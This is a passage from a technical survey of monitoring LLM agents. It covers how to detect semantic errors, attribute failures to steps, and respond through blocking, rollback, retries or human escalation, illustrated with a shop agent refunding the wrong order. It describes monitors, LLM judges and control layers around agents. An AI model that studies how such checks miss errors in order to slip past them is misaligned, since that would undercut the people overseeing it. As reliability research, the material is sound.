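| Halving | The model picks the half that contains the error, then halves it again | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Searching agent | An agent skims the outputs and opens the full record of steps it suspects | 65.9% | 30.3% |
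| Searching agent with re-running | The agent also tests its suspects by running the system again | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Halving is efficient when each choice of half is reliable, as it is when a programmer looks for the change that broke a program. A language model's choices are less reliable, and one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error. Finding one step among 32 takes five choices, so a model that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time would find the right step about 33% of the time.

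Reading step by step has a different weakness, since one early false alarm ends the search. But on Who&When it was the best of the three simple procedures for finding the step. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own traces are longer, so the model eventually has too much text to reread at each step.

The searching agent's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when it didn't have the correct answer to the task. A developer testing an agent on known questions has that answer, but a shop investigating a complaint may have to find it first.

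Early errors were harder to find than late ones in runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central orchestrator. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of this system's decisive errors come early, in planning and assigning work. A poor plan can look reasonable until something fails much later, whereas late errors tend to contradict evidence already in the trace.

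### What the trace has to contain

Who&When's traces record what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its runs impossible to attribute reliably. They measured the effect by removing information from their own traces and running the searching agent again:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
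| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

If the refund trace contains the call on A-71 but not the lookup result that the model read, an engineer can't tell whether the fault is in the agent, which may have copied the wrong line, or in the shop's software, which may have returned only the wrong order. Tracing products that leave out prompts and outputs by default therefore make it much harder to attribute failures, even when they record every call.

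### Re-running from a suspected step

Re-running replaces some of the guesswork with an experiment. TraceElephant comes with working copies of the systems that produced its traces, and the test goes like this:

1. The searching agent names up to three suspected steps. For each one, it states what went wrong and what a correct output would look like.
2. The system replays the run up to the suspected step and changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the error.
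3. The run continues for three more steps.
4. The method checks whether the new steps meet the stated expectation and whether the old problem has returned.

This raised step accuracy by three percentage points, or about six of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because longer continuations add unrelated randomness, and because a badly designed system may fail even after a good correction. The test therefore shows whether a correction improves the next few steps, but not whether it would have made the task succeed, which is what Who&When's definition requires.

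*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause of failure by intervening at that point and checking whether the task then succeeds. It recovered 18% to 28% of failed trials on web research and general assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems. The models were GPT-4o and Qwen3.

A successful re-run with a corrected step is weak evidence by itself that the step caused the failure, because agents often succeed on a second attempt without any correction, as GPT-5.4's uneven results on Microsoft's business tasks showed. A fair test would also re-run the original several times. Suppose the refund agent picks the right order in nine of ten corrected runs. If it does so in only two of ten uncorrected runs, the corrected step probably mattered. If it does so in eight, the original failure may have been due to chance.

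Re-running also requires saved states that the system can restart from and a safe environment to run it in. If a shop replayed the refund against its real payment service, it would issue the refund again each time.

### Following an error through the run

Many recent methods try to work out how information moved between steps, without running the agent again. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, does this in five stages:

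1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer. It derives the requirements for a correct answer from the user's request alone.
2. It divides the trace into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It traces the failed answer back through those links. It then reads forward again, marking where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
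4. It selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops.
5. A model judges, for each suspect, whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure.

In the refund run, EMFA would start from the message in step 5 and trace the order number back through the call in step 4 to step 3, where the wrong number first appeared. It would rule out the lookup in step 2 because that lookup returned correct information. The last stage is a prediction by GPT-4o, so it doesn't confirm that the correction would have worked.

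Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with other methods on Who&When. The figures are for identifying the exact step that caused the failure, without access to the correct answer. CHIEF, an earlier method, also builds a graph of causes.

| Method | 58 mostly long runs, hand-designed team | 126 shorter runs, automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole trace at once | 5.2% | 15.9% |
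| CHIEF | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Reading the whole trace at once was no better than guessing on the shorter runs, and both graph methods did far better. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is much less certain. On the longer runs, EMFA found the right step in 19 and CHIEF in 17. The comparison also mixes new measurements with figures from earlier papers, which later tests do not always reproduce. When *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran CHIEF, it found the right step in about 32.5% of the shorter runs.

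SIRCA, their own method, starts from a user's complaint. In one example, the user writes, "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" SIRCA labels three steps: the origin, where the agent assumed 40 without checking; the propagation, where a later calculation reused that value; and the manifestation, where the agent presented the wrong result. It then proposes repairs and estimates which of them would cut every path from the error to the complaint. If a run contains no complaint, as in Who&When, SIRCA writes one from what is known about the failure.

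With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of Who&When's shorter runs and EMFA in 40.5%. On the longer runs, both scored about 24%. SIRCA is given some information about the failure that EMFA has to infer, so the comparison isn't quite equal even with the same model.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing between neighbouring steps. If an answer one step away from the label counts as correct, SIRCA scores 56.9% on the shorter runs, and a model that reads the whole trace scores about 54%. This looser criterion is easy to meet when runs are short, but an answer one step off is often good enough for a developer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

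Using a newer model has not solved the problem. EMFA did better with GPT-4o than with three later open-weight models. SIRCA's accuracy on the shorter runs ranged from 39.7% with Kimi-K3 to 51.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the longer runs, its accuracy was highest with Kimi-K3, at 31.0%, and was 25.9% with Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol did not give the highest accuracy on either set of runs. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt identified the right step in 14.6% of runs on one benchmark and 5.2% on another.

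### A small model trained on labelled failures

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from labelled failures and does not reason in words. The model has fewer than 10 million parameters, not counting the text encoder that turns each step into a list of numbers. It combines each step's numbers with those of the steps before and after it. It treats earlier and later steps differently, because earlier steps help to show whether an action was wrong and later ones show its effects.

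ASCon also summarises what each agent did during the run and adds that summary to each of the agent's steps. This context helps because an order lookup might be normal for an agent that handles refunds but odd for one that only writes replies. The model then estimates the probability that each step is the decisive error and picks the most probable one.

Its results depend heavily on where the test runs come from:

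| Method | TracerTraj, exact step | Who&When, exact step |
|---|---|---|
| ASCon, trained on TracerTraj | 63.3% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole trace at once | 32.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's probabilities | Not reported | 43.5% |

ASCon was trained on 3,208 other runs from TracerTraj, a collection in which failures were labeled automatically by replaying runs and injecting faults. On Who&When, without further training, it no longer outperformed a prompted model.

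The last row is more encouraging. ASCon was right on 37 of Who&When's 184 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 41, but together they were right on 80. Separately, they could have been right on at most 78 different runs, so ASCon's list of probabilities must have helped the larger model on some runs where ASCon's first choice was wrong. A small trained model may therefore be more useful for narrowing the search than for giving the answer.

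A likely reason for the drop on Who&When is that injected errors leave recognisable traces in the wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word classifier that processes one turn at a time, so it can't compare a turn with anything earlier. On the test runs behind AgentForesight, it found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, but they would not have tied with a different mix of injected and natural errors.

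*Who&When Pro* has the same weakness. It contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error at a known location. However, in the two text-based systems whose traces include the agent's reasoning, Xu and Gao's classifier found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps using only each step's reasoning. A developer considering a trained attribution model should ask how it scored on failures without injected errors.

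### Several errors in one run

A run can fail because of several errors. The refund agent might misread the lookup, pay the wrong customer and then close the complaint without checking. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) aims to find all the errors in a trace by learning which kinds of error tend to follow one another.

EDGE builds a graph in which each node is a category of error. For two categories *A* and *B*, it calculates how often *A* comes first when both occur, and how much more common *B* is in runs that contain *A*:

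```
order    = share of runs with both errors in which A comes before B
increase = P(B | A occurs) − P(B | A does not occur)
```

If *B* occurs in 60% of runs with *A* and 20% of runs without it, the increase is 40 percentage points. EDGE links *A* to *B* when both quantities are high enough and enough runs support them.

Such links could still be coincidences, so EDGE tests some of them by rewriting a step to remove error *A*, continuing the run, and having a model judge whether *B* disappears. EDGE keeps all tool outputs unchanged, which isolates the effect on the agent's reasoning but can make the continuation unrealistic. For instance, if the correction changes a search query, the agent still receives the old query's results.

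The finished graph guides an LLM judge, which first lists the errors it sees and then looks again for those that the graph suggests would follow. Hou and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a benchmark in which annotators marked the category and location of every error. These are GPT-OSS-120B's scores:

| TRAIL traces | Category F1, without and with EDGE | Location accuracy, without and with EDGE | Category and location both right, without and with EDGE |
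|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks (GAIA) | 25.8 → 37.2 | 16.9 → 28.0 | 4.6 → 9.5 |
| Coding tasks (SWE-bench) | 22.1 → 30.1 | 2.6 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

On the research tasks, EDGE improved the judge's scores for locating errors and for identifying their types by about the same amount. On the coding tasks, it improved only the identification of types, and the judge almost never located the errors correctly. Hou and colleagues built the graph from all the annotated traces, including the test runs. Although the graph contains no labels for individual runs, the gain might be smaller on a new collection of traces.

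SIRCA can also return several causes. On 50 traces from telecommunications work, each with a user's complaint, it named at least one true cause in 47% of runs. About 20% of the steps it named were true causes, compared with 23% for a model that read the whole trace at once. SIRCA listed more steps than that model, so it missed fewer true causes but gave the developer more incorrect steps to check.

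### When experts blame different steps

All these scores measure agreement with human or automatic labels, and people often disagree about what caused a failure. TraceElephant's annotators had at least a year's experience with multi-agent systems and could see the complete traces. When they first labeled the failures independently, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, but a different group might have settled some of them differently.

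Experts can disagree about which steps caused a failure partly because they disagree about how the agents should have worked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have started with a web search blames the step where they started with code, while another accepts that start and blames a later step.

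The benchmark therefore keeps all the experts' answers and ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them. When the researchers sampled several answers from each language model, those answers covered many of the experts' views. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That is probably true to some extent, but a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match one of several labels.

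A short ranked list of likely steps, with reasons, is more useful to a developer than a single step number. In the refund run, the list might contain step 3, where the agent chose the wrong order, and step 4, where the payment service accepted an order that belonged to someone else. An ownership check at step 4 would stop this payment and protect other customers from the same mistake, even if every expert blamed step 3.

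## Combining the checks and responding to an alarm

No single check catches every semantic error, so a developer has to combine several and decide what happens when one fires. The checks around an agent and the rules for responding to them make up its reliability layer. The rules matter as much as the checks, because if the shop's harness detects the wrong order number but only logs it, the 40 dollars still go to the wrong person.

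A layer can respond to an alarm in six main ways:

| Response | What happens in the refund case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The harness refuses the call on A-71 | A false alarm stops a correct refund |
| Warn | The agent sees a warning and decides for itself | The agent may ignore it |
| Retry | The agent attempts the step again | It may repeat an action that had worked |
| Roll back | The harness restores an earlier state and the agent continues from there | It loses later work and can't recall a payment |
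| Abstain | The agent says that it can't complete the request | The customer gets no refund |
| Ask a person | An employee decides | It takes time, and the employee may approve without looking |

### Which checks run on every step

How long a check takes largely determines how often it can run. Dubey's statistical monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, including the code that prepares its signals. In *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful agents, a call to an LLM judge took about one to three seconds. The deep search runs described earlier averaged 49 steps, so judging every step would add about 49 seconds to two and a half minutes to each run.

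A judge that rereads the whole trace after every step also reads more each time. For a 49-step trace, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 49 = 1,225 steps, compared with 49 if it reads the finished trace once.

A sensible division for most agents is:

| When | Checks |
|---|---|
| Every step | Schemas, result contracts, a counter for repeated calls, a statistical monitor |
| Before a call that changes something | Ownership and other domain rules, comparison with the request |
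| When a cheap check raises suspicion | An LLM judge |
| Before the final answer | Recomputed totals, required calls, reading back the records |
| After a failed run | A search for the step that caused the failure |

Calls that move money are an exception to the third row. A judge that runs only after the statistical monitor raises an alarm would probably never check the refund on A-71.

### Escalating from a monitor to a judge

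In escalation, a lightweight detector checks every step, and a more resource-intensive one runs only when the first flags a possible problem. Dubey simulated this with a monitor that triggered calls to a judge. The combination recovered 83% of the detections that the judge would have made by checking every step, using 8% of the calls.

That simulation assumed a judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from recorded runs. It detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. When the simulation used these rates, the share of detections recovered fell to 43%, but the saving in calls remained. The simulation also used artificial signals, so even the 43% figure may not hold for a real agent.

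The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content in the agent's context. The monitor caught every run with corrupted content in the same collection. It did much worse on garbled data and wrong documents outside that collection, so a developer has to measure which detector is better at catching each kind of failure.

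If an alarm requires both the monitor and the judge to flag a run, the pair can catch at most 18% of the corrupted runs, because the judge doesn't flag the rest. If either can raise an alarm, the pair catches all the corrupted runs but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of correct runs and the judge 5%, independently. Requiring both gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and accepting either gives 14.5%. A shop could accept either alarm when the response is a quick extra check, and require both before ending a conversation.

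### Whether the shop can undo the action

The response to an alarm should depend on what the agent is about to do, because a false alarm about a database lookup leads to a repeated lookup, while a missed error in a payment may lose the whole payment. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a default policy for each. The examples here are from the shop.

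| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private note after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Paying a customer who would have to send the money back | Ask every time |
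| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

An undo command isn't enough to determine an action's class. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits had changed the same line, the merging program left the decision to a person.

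The classes are also open to dispute. The reviewer, one of the two authors, mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI. The reviewer agreed with the draft class for 75 of 148 tools and chose a higher one for 67. A developer should test the undo procedure before relying on it.

Requiring approval for every change soon becomes a burden. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that contained no attack. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption. A rule that requires approval for anything other than a read would have triggered 1,895 requests, so the five classes did not reduce the number.

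Blocking has a different cost. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. Each reversing step gets a score *φ* between 0 and 1. An exact reversal can score 1, one that leaves a loss such as a fee scores less, and a step with no reversal scores 0. The weakest step determines the result:

```
reversibility = min(φ₁, φ₂, ..., φₙ)
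```

The gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, it raised the average task score of four of six models, including Qwen3-8B, which rose from 0.35 to 0.46. On retail tasks, it lowered the scores of five of the six, including Qwen3.5-27B, which fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they reflect the drawbacks of refusing calls better than the benefits.

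The layer should require more evidence before it runs a call that is hard to reverse. A lookup might need only a valid schema, while a refund also needs an ownership check and a match with the customer's request. The shop can't use reversibility to decide which refunds to block, because a correct refund on A-17 is as hard to reverse as a wrong one on A-71.

The shop can also make it easier to undo mistakes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changing the tools, not improving the model or prompt, can make a completed action easier to undo. For example, the refund tool could hold each payment for an hour, during which the shop could cancel it for free.

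### When to ask a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c_w* the cost of a wrong action and *c_a* the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average, so the agent should ask when that exceeds *c_a*, which means when

```
p < 1 − c_a / c_w
```

If an employee's check costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $40, the agent should ask the employee whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. If a wrong refund costs only $4, the threshold is 50%. The rule assumes that the employee always decides correctly.

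Language models do not follow this rule reliably by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or ask. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, models that were not told the likely accuracy behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

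GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87% when it reasoned for longer and the prompt said that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to calculate the penalties made almost no mistakes when it was given the accuracy, but only about 84% of its decisions were correct when it had to estimate the accuracy itself. The difficult part is therefore estimating *p*. A developer can estimate it from the agent's past runs on similar requests and have the harness apply the threshold.

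### Retrying without repeating the action

A retry can turn a harmless fault into a semantic error. Suppose the agent correctly refunds A-17 but the payment service's reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and sends the refund again, so the customer receives 80 dollars.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks the records before it retries:

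1. The harness sends the call with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply is missing or ambiguous, the harness waits and reads the records.
3. If the change is there, it stops. If the change is absent, it repeats the call with the same key. If the records are unclear, it waits and reads them again.

The agents ran on Gemini Flash-Lite and used simulated tools to activate customer accounts and record invoices. When faults were frequent, agents that retried at once duplicated an action in 72% of the account runs and 76% of the invoice runs. The wrapper reduced both figures to 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the differences are large.

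In a separate test with fewer faults, about 58% of runs succeeded with immediate retries, 72% with the full wrapper and 80% when the harness checked the records but never retried. Most of the benefit evidently came from the check. An idempotency key protects only against repeating the same request. A refund on A-71 followed by one on A-17 would count as two different requests, and both would go through.

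### Rolling back to an earlier step

A retry repeats only one step, so it may not fix an error that began earlier. In the refund run, the agent chose the wrong order before it made the call, so repeating the call with that choice still in its context would probably produce the same error.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) save a checkpoint of the environment and the agent's context before each action. A reviewer model examines the run when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps, and checks again sooner if the run looks doubtful. If the run has gone wrong, a second prompt picks the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the problem, to preserve as much good work as possible.

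The harness then restores that checkpoint but keeps some of what the agent learned. For the refund agent, the harness should keep "order numbers need a hyphen", which is still true after a rollback, but drop "the customer has received the refund", which might no longer be true. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks.

The harness can restore only what it controls. If the agent has already refunded A-71, rolling back the conversation does not reverse the refund, and it removes the record of it from the agent's context. For payments, a rollback is useful after a payment call is blocked and before the agent tries again.

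### What to tell the agent before it tries again

Dubey tested what an agent needs to know after a failed check. The experiment used 55 runs in which a small agent had looked up figures and reported a wrong answer. The harness rolled each run back to the last step that gathered facts, gave the agent one of several messages, and let it continue. Dubey repeated every condition three times.

| What the agent received | Wrong runs recovered |
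|---|---|
| Nothing, just a new attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

In the earlier example of three returned items, naming the failed check would mean telling the agent that its total does not match the tool results. Giving the values would mean adding that it wrote $42 but the prices add up to $40.

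In the first row, 16% of runs recover by luck, so only recovery above that rate counts as an effect of the message. Naming the check is the only message whose advantage over a plain new attempt remains statistically significant after correcting for testing five messages. Supplying the values did no better, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The gap between 45% and 36% is only about five runs, which is too small to show that the values did harm.

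Across all 120 runs in the set, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. No correct runs became wrong, because the checks had flagged none of them. A detector with more false alarms would send correct runs back for another attempt, and some of those attempts would fail.

### Failures that a retry can't fix

In another test, Dubey injected five types of failure into 25 live runs and let the harness attempt a repair after each alarm from the monitor. Retrying fixed only one type of failure, in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and it worked in 4 of those 5 runs. When a tool was broken, the agent called it again and got the same broken result. Stopping early was the most useful response. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the harness ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

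The same reasoning applies to several errors in the shop:

- If the order database wrongly lists A-17 as refunded, the harness has to consult the payment provider's ledger.
- If the customer typed the wrong order number, only the customer can correct it.
- If the refund tool lacks permission to pay, the agent can't grant it. An employee has to.
- If the money has gone to the wrong person, an employee has to ask for it back.

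A layer should therefore limit retries and switch to another response when the same check fails twice. When a result contract fails, Dubey's harness escalates the problem instead of retrying, because the fault is probably in the tool.

### AgentTether: running a failed task again with guidance

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, join diagnosis and repair in one system. It starts when a run has failed and works as follows:

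1. The system divides the trace into units, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the result. It links units that follow one another or share a record or an error.
2. Two detectors mark unusual parts of the trace. The first learned what normal execution looks like from 21,143 successful runs, mostly of coding and command-line tasks. The second looks for steps that are unusual within this run.
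3. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the marked parts and names the root cause and the point where the run went wrong.
4. The system turns the diagnosis into short instructions at the start of the next run. A memory records which problems earlier attempts have fixed and which remain.
5. During the new run, the harness checks after each tool result and before it accepts a text reply. If the agent repeats a call, drifts from the task or forgets an instruction, the harness adds a reminder.

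In the refund case, the instruction might be to compare the order number with the customer's message before paying. The system avoids giving exact values so that the agent corrects its behaviour instead of copying an answer.

The test used customer-service tasks from τ-bench in retail, airline and banking. Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks on its first attempt, and each method then had up to three more attempts.

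| Method | All 123 failed tasks repaired | 83 banking tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt without feedback | 43% | 27% |
| The benchmark's assessment of the outcome | 39% | 20% |
| The agent's own reflection on the failure | 45% | 27% |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and instructions | 60% | 47% |
| The same, with reminders during the run | 69% | 59% |

The agent's own reflection did hardly better than no feedback. With GPT-5.4 on the banking tasks, the full system repaired 56 of 86 failures (65%), compared with 17% for retries without feedback. With Qwen3.7-max, the full system also used about 13% fewer tokens than plain retries, because the agent wasted fewer steps.

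The reminders address agents' tendency to stop following the instructions from a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all agents followed the instructions at first, but 29% had broken at least one by the fifth tool call and more than half had by the thirteenth. In banking, adding reminders repaired 13 tasks that instructions alone did not, but failed to repair 3 that instructions alone had repaired. The harness intervened an average of 11 times per task in the first group and 29 times per task in the second. Repeated warnings about a necessary action can apparently make the agent replan instead of carrying it out.

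These repair rates depend on knowing which runs failed. The benchmark provided that information and ended the attempts as soon as one succeeded. A live shop would need its own detector to decide when to retry and when to stop, and each false alarm would start a new run of a task the agent had already completed. Zhao and colleagues did not test the system on successful runs. A shop would also have to deal with any payments from the first attempt before starting another.

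### AgentFixer: correcting the agent between runs

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, use detectors to improve the agent itself. They applied their tools to the logs of CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system for business tasks. There are fifteen tools, four of which follow fixed rules and eleven of which use an LLM judge:

| What the tools examine | Number of tools | Example of a problem |
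|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared with the system prompt | 3 | A required summary is missing |
| The system prompt itself | 4 | An example contradicts an instruction |
| Outputs compared with the system prompt | 3 | The output has the wrong format |
| Odd characters and repetition | 2 | The model repeats the same symbol |
| Python code | 1 | A syntax error |
| Consistency between stages | 2 | The action contradicts the stated reasoning |

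Two further tools look for root causes. One reads the agents' raw outputs, and the other looks for patterns in the detectors' findings. In one case, the second tool found that an input used the field name "applications" where the prompt expected "available_apps".

The logs came from 24 AppWorld tasks that CUGA attempted with GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick. Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64% to 88%, although CUGA solved 14 of the 24 tasks with GPT-4o. Many of the flagged problems were harmless, such as a small departure from an instruction. The researchers did not measure the detectors' recall or false-alarm rates against human labels. A tool that flags most calls can't sensibly block them, but it can help a developer find recurring problems.

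Mulian and colleagues then revised CUGA's prompts by correcting examples that contradicted the instructions and making variable names consistent. On 204 GitLab tasks from WebArena, the share that the system solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral. They didn't compare these prompts with ones that developers had revised without the tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diagnosis. Much of the benefit may also come from fewer formatting errors, since parsing problems caused about 38% of the task failures they had seen in production.

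Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task makes the failure easier to diagnose. Mulian and colleagues compared 26 failed runs with successful ones by another model. In 12 cases, this gave a better explanation than reading the failed run alone, and in the other 14 it was about as good. For example, one task was to report how many days of a music subscription remained. GPT-4o blamed the agent that writes the final answer when it had only the failed run, but with both runs it found that another agent had rounded the number incorrectly.

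### Abstaining

Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers even if the agent chooses at random which answers to withhold. A useful abstention rule must therefore withhold more wrong answers than a random selection of the same size would.

Gurram's monitor makes no model calls. It abstains at the second validation or tool error in a run, or when an answer fails the crude number check described earlier. It also logs words that express uncertainty but does not act on them.

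Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks with and without the monitor. A simple text-matching score counted 55.8% of the answers as wrong without it. With the monitor, the agent abstained on 33.5% of the tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell to 32.8%. Random abstention on the same number of tasks would have left

```
55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%
```

About 19 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from answering less often, and only about 4 from choosing the right answers to withhold.

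The stricter scoring compared each run's calls and reported values with the correct tool results. It covered 475 of the tasks, and the monitor had abstained on 186 of them. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have included about 130 wrong answers, because 70% of all the answers were wrong. With the monitor, the number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41. Some of this is variation between the two sets of runs, but the monitor chose when to abstain no better than chance.

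The rule about repeated errors looked useful under the text-matching score, where 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. But many of those errors arose because the harness didn't give the model the tools' schemas. Once it did, malformed calls mostly disappeared and the rule fired in only 2.7% of runs. The rule also can't detect the A-71 type of error. When Gurram replaced a correct argument with a wrong but valid one, it fired in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% on the same tasks without the change.

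When a check relevant to a request fails, such as the comparison of order numbers, a shop's agent should abstain and pass the case to an employee.

### The refund to A-71 in a complete layer

Suppose the shop has built such a layer. The customer writes, "Please refund the $40 for order A-17." The agent mistypes the number in its first lookup, lists recent orders and picks A-71, which belongs to someone else.

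| Point in the run | Check | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Code reads the order number and amount | One $40 refund on A-17 expected | Save this for later checks |
| The agent looks up `A17` | Schema | Fails | Return the error and let the agent retry |
| A lookup lists A-17 and A-71 | Result contract | Passes | Continue |
| The agent writes that it will refund A-71 | Statistical monitor | No alarm | Continue |
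| The agent calls `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)` | Schema and existence | Passes | Continue to the next check |
| The same call | Reversibility class | Hard to recover | Require the next two checks |
| The same call | Ownership | Fails | Block |
| The same call | Match with the saved request | Fails | Block, roll back to the lookup and name the failed checks |
| The agent calls `refund(order_id="A-17", amount=40)` | All the checks on the first call | Passes | Send the call with an idempotency key |
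| The payment service times out | Payment ledger | Refund on A-17 present | Do not send it again |
| The agent is ready to reply | All payments made in this conversation | $40 on A-17 and nothing else | Continue |
| The agent writes its reply | Comparison with the trace and ledger | Matches | Send the reply |

Every check in the table is ordinary code except the small statistical monitor, so the layer needs no LLM judge for this request. If the agent chose A-71 again after the rollback, the harness would pass the case to an employee and show the customer's message, both orders and the names of the failed checks on one screen.

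A less precise request needs checks that take more work. If the customer writes "refund my last order", the code has no order number to compare, so the harness can give a judge the message and the customer's orders with their dates. If the judge disagrees with the agent or is unsure, the agent asks the customer, "Do you want a refund for the kettle, order A-17?"

If the shop checked only at the end of the run, it would discover the error after the payment. The harness should then stop the agent from making more payments and alert an employee. It should not roll back the conversation, because the trace is the shop's record of why the 40 dollars are missing.

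## Testing whether a detector works

A shop that has built these checks still needs to know how many wrong refunds they catch and how many correct ones they interrupt. A sound test goes roughly in this order:

1. Write down what a correct run is before looking at the detector's verdicts. For the refund, it is one $40 payment on A-17, no other payment, and an accurate reply.
2. Collect labelled runs, both healthy and faulty. Some of the failures should be the agent's own, and error injection can supply the rest.
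3. Choose a control. For an injected error, this is the same task without the error. For a detector that makes the agent abstain, it is random abstention at the same rate.
4. Freeze the detector, including its prompt, threshold and model version.
5. Report recall for each type of error and the false-alarm rate on healthy runs, with the number of runs behind each figure.
6. Work out how many alarms would be right at the failure rate expected in real use.
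7. Repeat the test on tasks and on a model that played no part in building the detector.

Gurram's study of 13 models is a useful example because it scored the same runs in several ways and got very different answers.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Each task in Gurram's benchmark had a reference text that described the task instead of giving the answer. For a question about the weather in Mumbai, the reference text was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which can't be used to check whether the temperature in an answer came from the weather tool.

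Gurram therefore wrote a validator, a program that compares the trace with what the right calls would have returned. The tools were simulators for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Apart from the calendar, they always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can work out the right result for itself. The validator has four parts, shown here with examples from the refund:

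| Part | What it checks | A run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The required calls ran, in the right order where order matters | The agent reports a refund without calling `refund` |
| Parameters | The calls ran with the right arguments | The agent refunds A-71 |
| State | The agent made the requested changes and no others | The agent refunds A-17 twice |
| Answer | The values in the reply match the correct results | The agent refunds $40 and reports $42 |

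A run is correct only if it passes every part that applies. The state check, for example, doesn't apply to a question about the weather.

Gurram compared the validator with two scoring methods that use the reference texts. Word matching accepts an answer that contains the start of the reference or one of its first few longer words. The other method is a majority vote of three LLM judges. These are the shares of runs that each method counted as correct:

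| Model | Validator | Word matching | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
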